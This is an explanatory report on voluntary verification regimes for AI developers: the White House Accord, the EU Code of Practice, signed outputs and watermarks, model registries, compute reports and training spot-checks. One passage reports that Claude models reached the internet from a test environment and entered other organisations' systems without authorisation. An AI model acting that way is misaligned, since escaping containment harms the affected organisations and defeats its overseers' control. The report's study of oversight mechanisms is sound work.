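# Opt-in verification of AI developers and those who decline to take part

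## What opt-in verification is and who stays outside it

Opt-in verification means checking what AI developers say about their models, outputs or computing power, under rules that bind only the developers who choose to accept them. Because joining is voluntary, founders can set up a scheme quickly, without legislation or a treaty, but a developer who dislikes the terms can stay out.

As of December 2026, two such schemes involve the largest developers. Six American companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short pledge from September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Twenty-one companies have signed all of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Some of the biggest American companies are missing from one list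 or the other, and the large Chinese developers are missing from both.

### The basic terms

An attestation is a statement by a developer about its model, output or computing power, made in a form that others can check at least in part. "We take safety seriously" is not an attestation, because nothing anyone could observe would show it to be false. "We trained this model on 5,000 chips for three months" is one, because purchase records, electricity bills and computer logs all bear on it. There are four main kinds:

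- A signed output is a text, image or other file with a cryptographic mark that ties it to the developer or system that produced it.
- A registry entry is a record of a model, with facts such as who made it and for what use, in a list that a government or other body keeps.
- A compute report is a developer's statement of how much computing power it owns, or how much it used to train a model, often in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer).
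- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Verification is a check of an attestation by someone other than the party that made it. A company's own safety team, however good, cannot verify the company's attestations in this sense, because it is part of the company.

A relying party, such as a browser, social media platform, corporate buyer, cloud provider or regulator, must then decide how to treat things that come with or without an attestation. Its default treatment is what it does with anything that has no attestation. For example, a platform that receives an unsigned image can show it like any other, add a warning, or refuse it. If the platform shows it like any other, the developer loses nothing by leaving off the signature, however good the signature technology is. The default treatment may matter more than the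 attestation to a developer deciding whether to join, though designers of these schemes tend to put their effort into the attestation.

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity (outputs, models or computing power) that falls under the regime. It can't be calculated from a list of signatories, because it measures activity rather than the number of companies. A regime that nine out of ten developers have joined might cover 30% or 99% of the world's AI computing power.

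### Cheating is a different problem from never joining

A participant is a developer or state that has joined an opt-in regime, though it may still cheat. A non-participant has never joined, so it has made no commitment under the regime that it could break.

Two developers might each train a model larger than an opt-in regime allows. One has joined the regime and reports half the computing power it really uses, while the other never joined. An inspector with the right to enter the participant's data centres can count the chips, read the logs and compare them with the report. More inspection rights, such as shorter notice, more sites and interviews with staff, make the lie harder to keep up. These rights don't help with the developer that never joined, because it has filed no report to check and has not agreed to let anyone in. The inspector may not even know that its data centre exists. The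 regime's managers can also punish a participant that cheats by expelling it or withdrawing the benefits of membership, but they can't do either to a non-participant.

Each extra inspection right makes it harder for participants to cheat, but it also makes other developers less willing to join. A regime designed only to prevent cheating may therefore be very strict and have very few participants.

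Almost all the recent trouble at the large laboratories has involved participants. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed test incidents of their own. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies have signed the EU Code. Whether or not these incidents count as cheating, they are the easier kind of case because the company is known, it has disclosed something, and a regulator can write to it and expect an answer.

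### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and the executives of six companies signed the Accord on September 29, 2026. It contains four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones of their time:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
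- an internal team that checks whether those controls work as intended and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of all these people and sees to it that the company fixes the problems.

Only the external auditor does verification in the strict sense, because the controls, the checking team and the board committee are all part of the company. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, so the first relying party under the Accord is the company. A buyer or a regulator would need a further arrangement to learn what the auditor found.

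The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised them before. The agreement creates no legal duty now and sets no penalties, but it leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

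Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, even though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*).

In September the Accord contained no dates. Some were added on December 3, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. The Jerusalem Post's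 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that uses the word "aim".

The order of these steps is a little odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, and the board is to review compliance by the same day the standards are due. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. Still, the December dates are an improvement in one respect, because they are easier to check from outside than "robust internal controls". Anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor, and which one.

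Most public criticism has been about the conduct of the companies that signed. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was unwise to put so much faith in self-policing, and pointed to the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Jia's worry is about participants, but the liability and regulation Pascal wanted would also cover developers that didn't sign.

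### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and signing the EU Code is one way for a company to show that it meets them. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the date those duties became enforceable. The Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025, in three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

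A provider of the most advanced models that signs the EU's GPAI Code of Practice must have a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it manages the risks of those models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one part of the Framework, in which the provider must say who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The provider must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An outsider can check this attestation. For example, if the Framework names a risk committee, a regulator can ask when it last met and what it was allowed to spend.

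The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission adds names as it confirms signatures, so very recent signatories may be missing. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, Nvidia and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

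Putting the two lists side by side gives a rather surprising picture.

| Developer | White House Accord | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Signed | Safety and Security chapter only |
| Meta, Nvidia | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Not signed | Signed |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not signed | Not signed |

Every American company listed signed at least one of the two agreements. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon each signed only one, which suggests that companies don't simply divide into those willing to make safety commitments and those unwilling. The terms and setting of each agreement seem to matter a lot, so it would probably be a mistake to read a missing signature as a general refusal to be checked.

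### Why developers stay out

Some non-participants object to the terms. Meta is the clearest example because it stated its objections publicly. In July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU Code. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kaplan said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also called it over-reach that would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. The heads of several European companies had also complained that they needed more time to comply with the rules.

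These are serious objections. If a voluntary code asks for more than the law does, a company that signs takes on extra duties, and it can reasonably refuse those while still obeying the law. The European Commission disagrees with Meta about uncertainty, and promises signatories more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance some other way. But there is evidence for Meta's view. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out, the Commission published a legal analysis of how to interpret just one of the Code's commitments, and concentrated on the measure about allocating responsibilities because it most needed clarification. On the other hand, a company that refuses the Code still has to comply with the Act, which is less detailed, and Kroet notes that companies outside the Code can expect more inspections. Refusing lets a company choose how to comply, but it is hard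 to see how it makes the company's legal position more certain.

Meta's later conduct fits the view that it objected to the terms. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the White House Accord to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, and Stan adds that Zuckerberg sent a draft round before the lunch. A less charitable reading, compatible with the first, is that Meta wanted to avoid penalties. Zuckerberg's draft contains no penalties, whereas the text Meta refused is tied to a law that has them.

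Other developers are outside the jurisdiction. The Accord is a pact between an American president and American companies, so no Chinese or European developer had the chance to refuse it. Location explains less for the EU Code, because the AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its offices. Most of the Code's best-known signatories are American, and a Chinese developer could sign it too. But distance reduces the pressure to sign, because a regulator will find it hard to fine a company with no staff, offices or bank accounts within reach.

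Cost keeps out some developers who have no objection in principle. Google can easily afford an external auditor and an independent board committee, but a university laboratory or a start-up with ten employees may not have enough independent directors to form a committee. Designers can make joining easier for small developers. The EU applies the most demanding chapter of its code only to the most advanced models and supplies a form for documenting the others, and some quite small companies are on its list of signatories.

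Opt-in verification also leaves out people whom nobody can ask to join. Joining the EU Code requires a company, with someone entitled to sign for it, to fill in a form and email it to the Commission's AI Office. But thousands of people download openly released models, alter them on their own machines and share the results, sometimes under a pseudonym. They have not refused to join, and most have probably never heard of the Code, so no change to its terms will bring them in.

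The last group has something to hide, such as a model that would fail the tests or a training run the developer wants to keep secret. No company gives this as its reason. A developer in this position can repeat Meta's objections word for word, and outsiders couldn't distinguish them from sincere objections by the words alone.

Microsoft and Amazon show how hard it can be to tell why a developer declined. Jurisdiction, cost and anonymity can't explain their refusal of the Accord, and they seem unlikely to have been hiding from auditors, since both signed the more demanding EU text. That leaves some objection to this particular agreement, perhaps to its wording or to signing a pledge that a competitor had drafted, but this is guesswork.

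### Most of the developers, and less than half of the risk

The reason for staying out matters because it affects how dangerous the non-participants are. A small example with invented numbers shows how much.

Suppose that ten developers can build a model capable of causing a disaster. Left unchecked, each would cause 10 disasters in a thousand years, on average. A regime with good verification cuts that to 1 for each developer that joins. If nine join, the regime does a lot of good, because the total falls from 100 disasters in a thousand years to 19. But the one developer that stays outside accounts for 10 of those 19, which is more than half of the remaining risk.

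That assumes the outsider is no more dangerous than the others were before they joined. If it stayed out because it has something to hide, it may well be more dangerous. The table shows the result if it is five times as dangerous, then compares two possible improvements.

| Situation | Disasters per 1,000 years from participants | From the outsider | Total | Share outside the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
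| Outsider as risky as the others once were | 9 | 10 | 19 | 53% |
| Outsider five times as risky | 9 | 50 | 59 | 85% |
| The same, with perfect inspection of participants | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| The same, but the outsider joins | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0% |

Perfect inspection, which no real inspectorate has achieved, would reduce the total from 59 to 50. If the outsider joined, the total would fall to 14 without any improvement in inspection.

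The general formula is short. Let *c* be the share of developers who join, *k* the factor by which verification cuts a participant's risk, and *m* how risky the average outsider is compared with the average participant before joining. The share of the remaining risk that lies outside the regime is then

(1 − *c*) × *m* ÷ [(1 − *c*) × *m* + *c* ÷ *k*].

Better inspection raises *k*, which lowers the total risk but increases the outsiders' share of it. Each further increase in *k* lowers the total by less, because the outsiders' part doesn't change. The reason for staying out also matters, because it affects *m*. A company that refuses over legal wording may have an *m* of about 1, or below 1 if it runs a careful safety programme. For a developer hiding a dangerous model, *m* could be 5 or 50.

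Nobody knows the real values of *m*, and the example treats the ten developers as equals, which real developers are not. The EU's list includes Google and OpenAI as well as companies with a tiny fraction of their computing power. One more signature, from Meta or DeepSeek, could matter more than ten from small companies, which would lengthen the list by almost half but leave the risk from frontier models about the same.

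## Signed and labelled outputs

Signed outputs are the attestations the public is most likely to see, because a platform can show the result of a check beside a picture. Developers mark what their models produce mainly by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a pattern in the content itself. An image with neither could have come from a camera, from a developer that marks nothing, or from a developer that marks everything, if a website later removed the mark. How much an observer can conclude from a missing mark depends largely on how many other images have one.

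### How a content credential works

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium that calls the records content credentials. For example, an image generator might produce a picture of a flooded street and attach a credential to it.

1. The generator's software writes a set of assertions, which are short statements about the file, such as "an AI system created this image".
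2. The software computes a hash of the image. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from data, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. The credential sits inside the image file, so the software leaves that part of the file out of the calculation, as ImgKey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* explains. The hash becomes one more assertion.
3. The software lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a document called the claim.
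4. The developer signs the claim with a private key that only it holds. A signing certificate links the matching public key to the developer's name.
5. Someone opens the picture in a viewer that supports the standard. The viewer checks the signature with the public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the credential. It then looks up whether the certificate comes from an issuer on a trust list.

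If a forger edits the image, its hash changes and the viewer reports a mismatch. Editing the assertion about AI also causes a mismatch, because the claim contains a hash of the original assertion. The forger could rewrite the claim too, but would need the developer's private key to sign it as the developer. If the forger signed with a different key, the viewer would show a different signer.

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity but does not settle which signers deserve it. A separate C2PA Trust List determines that, according to ImgKey's *C2PA overview*. A small developer could therefore follow the standard exactly and still appear in a viewer as an unknown signer.

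A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular key made certain statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. A camera that signs its pictures will sign a photograph of a computer screen showing an AI-made image. A real photograph of a 2019 flood keeps its valid credential when someone posts it with a caption about yesterday's storm.

The credential is also easy to lose. A screenshot makes a new file with the same picture but no credential, and many social media platforms strip such metadata (information stored in a file alongside the content) to save bandwidth and protect privacy. The viewer then can't tell whether there ever was a credential. So although a broken signature is good evidence of tampering, viewers can infer little about a file's history from a missing one.

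### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. A developer can watermark an image by making tiny changes to the finished pixels. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture, so their developers can also put a pattern in the starting noise.

In a common design for watermarking text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, green and red, and the model favours the green ones. Someone writing without the key picks green words about half the time, so a 200-word passage would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. Such a passage would reach 140 green words by chance only about once in a hundred million times. A 20-word passage would reach the same proportion, 14 green words, about once in 17 times, so short texts can't hold a reliable watermark.

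| | Signed credential | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the file's metadata | In the pixels, sound or words |
| What a positive check shows | A named signer made these statements about this exact file | The content very probably came from a system using a particular key |
| What it leaves open | Whether the statements are true | Whether the content is misleading, and who asked for it |
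| After a screenshot | Gone | Often still detectable |
| What a negative check can mean | Nobody signed the file, or the credential was lost | Nobody marked the content, editing weakened the mark, or the detector was for another company's mark |

The last possibility in the table is a practical problem. Detecting a watermark requires knowing its pattern, and some companies don't share theirs. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports that Google had released its detector by early 2025 but Meta had not. Someone with an image of unknown origin would have to run every company's detector, and even then could not rule out a generator that has no watermark.

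Developers can both sign and watermark their images. If the watermark contains an identifier, a viewer can use it to find a copy of a credential lost in a screenshot by searching a database. This does not help with images from developers who do neither.

### What an unmarked image tells a viewer

Developers of AI generators can mark their output, and people then learn to treat a mark as a sign of AI. Camera makers and news organisations can instead sign authentic photographs, and people may come to suspect whatever has no signature. C2PA's standard supports both strategies. YouTube, for example, shows a "captured with a camera" notice on videos whose credentials confirm they were recorded that way.

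In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 400 are AI-made and 600 are photographs. If none are marked, an image picked at random has a 40% chance of being AI-made. The table shows how that chance changes for images that have no mark or signature.

| What people mark or sign | Images without a mark or signature | AI-made images among them | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
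| 60% of AI-made images | 760 | 160 | 21% |
| 95% of AI-made images | 620 | 20 | 3% |
| 10% of photographs | 940 | 400 | 43% |
| 50% of photographs | 700 | 400 | 57% |
| 95% of photographs | 430 | 400 | 93% |

When photographers sign 10% of their pictures, a missing signature raises the chance that an image is AI-made only from 40% to 43%, which is of little use. A platform that put a warning on every unsigned image would wrongly flag 540 real photographs. If photographers signed 95%, it would wrongly flag 30, and a warning might be reasonable, much as browsers now warn about the minority of websites without encryption. When 60% of AI-made images are marked, a missing mark is more informative than a missing signature at 10%, but an unmarked image still has about a one in five chance of being AI-made. A missing signature or mark becomes really informative only near full adoption.

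The general formula is useful because both strategies are in use at once. Let *a* be the share of images that are AI-made, *p* the share of those that have a mark, and *q* the share of photographs that have a signature. The AI-made share of the rest is

*a*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)].

If *p* and *q* are equal, this reduces to *a*. So if developers mark 95% of AI-made images and photographers sign 95% of photographs, an image with neither a mark nor a signature has a 40% chance of being AI-made, the same as if no scheme existed. Only 50 of every 1,000 images would have neither, which is a big improvement, but a viewer learns nothing about the origin of those 50 from the missing mark and signature.

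The calculation also treats all AI-made images alike. Suppose that 40 of the 400 are meant to deceive, and that their makers all choose tools that leave no mark. Those 40 are 4% of the whole collection. If developers mark 240 of the harmless AI-made images, the 40 are 5.3% of the 760 images without a mark. An unmarked image is then less likely to be AI-made than an image picked at random from the whole collection, but slightly more likely to be an AI-made image meant to deceive.

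### How much gets marked and labelled

Real adoption was far below 95% when researchers last measured it. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators, giving each a neutral request ("A PhD student") and a request for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the images, the documentation and any public code for marks.

The study found machine-readable marks in images from 19 of the 50 generators (38%). Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, as did six of the 15 services that openly built on another company's model and three of the 15 apps that didn't name their model. On Hugging Face, a site where people share and run open models, two of ten did. Twelve of the 19 used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks, with Google's Gemini using both. Only nine generators put a visible label on the deepfake,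 and five of those let users remove it, often by paying.

These figures are likely somewhat low, because the test would have missed a secret watermark with no public detector. They were also collected before any legal duty to mark images applied. The pattern is still useful, because a few large companies can account for most of the images in circulation. The share of generators that mark their images is therefore a poor guide to the share of images that are marked, and may well understate it.

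A mark is of little use to someone scrolling through a feed unless the platform reads it and shows a label. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own generator, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

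The results were slightly better in March 2026. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, highlights that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. So the system can work when a generator and a platform handle the same signals properly.

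Marking can lose most of its benefit if platforms fail to label marked images. Suppose again that developers mark 240 of the 1,000 images in the example. If a platform labels 67% of those, 28.5% of the unlabelled images are AI-made, compared with 21% if it labels them all. At Instagram's rate the figure is 38%, almost the same as with no marking.

People can also check an image with the developer's own detector, if there is one. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports an August 2026 test of thirteen companies. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. So even when a company marks its output, a negative result from its detector is weak evidence that the image wasn't made with its generator.

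### How labels affect the images without them

Labels may also change what people think of unlabelled images. Pennycook and colleagues found that when a platform puts warnings on some false stories, readers put more trust in stories without one, because they assume those have passed a check. They called this the implied truth effect. It wasn't obvious that the effect would carry over to AI labels, which don't mark anything as false, since a true story can have an AI-made illustration.

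*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested AI labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person saw 24 imitation social media posts and said whether they believed each one. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-made image, and there were six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI-made image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

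Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they were not. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with AI-made images. Overall, the groups with labels were worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was very small and only just statistically significant.

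The result for ordinary photographs looks like the implied truth effect, though Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that AI labels may instead draw attention away from older kinds of misinformation. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover in a similar experiment with news headlines. So the evidence is mixed, and the effects are at most a few percentage points in the best-measured case. The participants also knew that their task was to spot false claims. People on a real platform spend a few seconds on a post and may rely on labels more, or fail to notice them.

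If the effect is real, it gives non-participants an unearned advantage, because an unmarked fake becomes more believable as other developers mark their images more reliably. The experiment offers some support for this worry. People who saw faulty labels did worse on false claims with AI-made images than people who saw correct ones, so they were relying on labels that were sometimes missing. Even so, about 76% of those who had seen labels said they would like them on real platforms.

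### The EU's marking duties

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use such systems must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. For systems already on the market before August 2, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the deadline for marking at December 2, 2026. The companies without a public detector in August may have been relying on this later deadline.

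Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It also lists exemptions, including source code, spell-checking, image captions and messages between machines.

Providers can choose to show compliance by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), or marking code. It is separate from the code for general-purpose models that Meta refused to sign. A provider that signs the marking code must usually mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text of under 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no mark.

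Signatories must also offer a detector, which is normally free, and try to preserve existing metadata on images that users feed into their systems. By February 2, 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's separately. That would remove one of the main reasons a negative result now means so little, at least for images from companies that take part.

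The code is much weaker on platforms. It only encourages signatories that run a platform or search engine to preserve metadata, even though Indicator's audits found large losses on platforms. China has gone further, requiring platforms to review and label AI content since September 2025, as Indicator notes. This puts a duty on the relying party as well as on the developer.

More than 180 organisations had signed the marking code by the time the duties began. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 by November 18, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. These totals are of little use for measuring coverage, because the provider list includes Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta has also signed, which is further evidence that it refused to sign the other code because of its terms.

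xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI are not on the list. It would be a mistake to conclude that they don't mark their images, because Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks on images from all three in 2025. As with the code for general-purpose models, providers that don't sign still have the legal duty and can expect closer scrutiny, according to Paul, Weiss.

### Models that anyone can download

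The law is much less effective for models that people run on their own computers. When someone makes an image with ChatGPT, OpenAI's computers add the marks before the user receives the file. With a downloaded model, the user controls every step. Separate code often adds the watermark after the model has finished the picture, and a user with modest programming skills can delete that code.

Signed metadata has a further problem when software runs on a user's own computer, because the software needs the private key to sign an image. Anyone who downloads the software could extract the key and sign whatever they like, so the signature would no longer prove anything about who made the image. The marking code allows for this by relaxing its rules on protecting keys for software that runs locally.

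Article 50 covers AI systems, such as an app or website with a model inside it, but doesn't directly cover models. Developers who publish only a model have no duty to mark its outputs, though EU guidelines encourage them to build marks in, as Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains. A company that turns the model into an app does have the duty, even if the app is open source. It may rely on the model developer's watermark, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* it must show that the watermark works. Rijsbosch and colleagues read the Act as placing no duties on end-users, which would leave a person making images at home free to omit the marks.

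The marking code requires signatories to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but those who release their work under an open-source licence need only advise against removal in the documentation. A stricter rule would probably conflict with the licence and would be almost impossible to enforce.

Marks are often missing even when no one is trying to evade detection. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish some of the most popular open image models, both use an open-source watermarking tool. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran its detector on images from other companies' services built on those models, and in many cases found no watermark. The services had probably never switched the tool on. Rijsbosch and colleagues want the main model developers to build watermarking into the image-generating process, so that users would have to work to remove the marks. Because so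 many services depend on so few models, this could quickly increase marking among people who don't object to it.

It would have less effect on people who want unmarked images, since copies of older models will remain available. To catch their images, a platform would need forensic detection software, which looks for traces of AI generation in unmarked content. The marking code makes such software optional because the code's drafters judged in June 2026 that none was yet reliable enough to meet the law's standards.

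## Registries, compute reports and safety cases

A watermark can identify the system that made a picture, but it can't show whether that system could help someone build a weapon. Anyone worried about that risk needs attestations about the model or its developer, such as registry entries, compute reports and safety cases.

### Model registries

Governments that keep a registry usually ask for routine details such as a model's purpose, its computational size and the main features of its algorithm. Some also want benchmark scores, a list of hazards or a safety assessment. *AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, proposes that each national government keep a central registry of frontier models, containing ordinary commercial facts and safety-relevant facts about the models and the companies that deploy them.

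Under this proposal, developers would have to file before releasing a qualifying model to the public. A government could also run the database as an opt-in scheme using the same form, but a missing entry would mean something different. If filing is compulsory, a large model on sale without an entry suggests that its developer has broken the law, whereas in an opt-in scheme the developer may simply have chosen not to file.

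China has the best-known compulsory system. The Cyberspace Administration of China began with a registry of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see in a feed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) cites this registry as an early example of AI oversight. Since August 2023 the agency has also required filings for generative AI services that are open to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion. A company submits a security assessment with supporting material, such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords, and officials test the model themselves. Much of the testing covers politically forbidden content, so an accepted filing is weak evidence that a model is safe in other ways.

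An accepted service receives a filing number, which it must display. This makes registration a condition of use, because relying parties can easily check for the number. An app store can refuse an app that has no number without understanding the model behind it. In August 2023 Apple removed many ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store after telling their developers that such services needed a permit.

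A false entry might understate a model's size or leave out a hazard that the developer found in testing. Officials with access to the model have a fair chance of discovering some lies, such as a false claim that it refuses certain requests, but much less chance of discovering a test result that the company never wrote down. An entry can also become false without anyone lying, if the developer keeps updating the model under the same name.

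When a developer files nothing, the registrar can still find a product on public sale, because customers have to be able to find it. The registrar can't find a model this way if the company uses it only internally. The duty McKernon and colleagues propose begins at public deployment, so a developer could use a powerful model for its own research for months before having to file anything with the registrar.

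### Estimating the size of a training run

A compute report contains a number that outsiders can often work out for themselves. For a language model, the usual estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter.

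For example, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) = 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP.

Lawmakers have used compute totals as thresholds for regulation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international agreements, defines a compute threshold as the quantity of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. A US reporting requirement, since revoked, started at 10^26 FLOP.

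| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion parameters, 13 trillion tokens | 1.56 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same run, if the developer admits to only 6 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3, counting the 37 billion parameters it uses for each token | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
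| DeepSeek-V3, wrongly counting all 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The last two rows use figures from DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, which gives 14.8 trillion training tokens. Like many recent models, DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and counting all of them would exaggerate its training compute eighteenfold. DeepSeek has joined neither of the main opt-in schemes, yet it published enough for anyone to calculate the compute, so a developer that files no report isn't necessarily keeping the information secret.

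The formula also leaves out a lot of the compute used to generate text during development. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones. Generating each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, whether or not the developer later trains on it. Developers may also use one model to write training data for another. Unless a rule specifies whether this compute counts, honest developers can report quite different totals for similar projects.

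A verifier can compare the declared total with what the hardware could have done. An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and large runs often achieve about 40% of that. So 5,000 of them working for 90 days would perform about 5,000 × 7.8 million seconds × 4 × 10^14, or 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP. This matches the first row of the table. If the developer declared only 6 trillion tokens, that would imply its chips ran at about 18% of their top speed. That is low enough to raise questions, but it doesn't prove under-reporting, since some training runs are inefficient.

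### Rerunning part of a training run

A verifier could check a training run by repeating all of it, but repeating a few pieces takes much less compute. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed checking selected stretches of training, and in 2021 Jia and colleagues developed a similar idea under the name Proof-of-Learning. Shavit, then at Harvard, turned this idea into a design that governments could use to enforce rules on large training runs.

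During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at that moment. *SciCheck* (2026) has a clear version of the spot-check:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one it saves the starting checkpoint, a record of the data used, and the parameters at the end.
2. It combines hashes of these records into a single hash and publishes that on a ledger. It can't then alter a record without causing a mismatch.
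3. A random draw decides which segments the verifier will check. The draw uses a number that didn't exist when the developer published the hash, so the developer can't do the chosen segments honestly and invent the rest.
4. The verifier loads a starting checkpoint, repeats that segment with the recorded data and measures how far the result is from the declared one, relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment.

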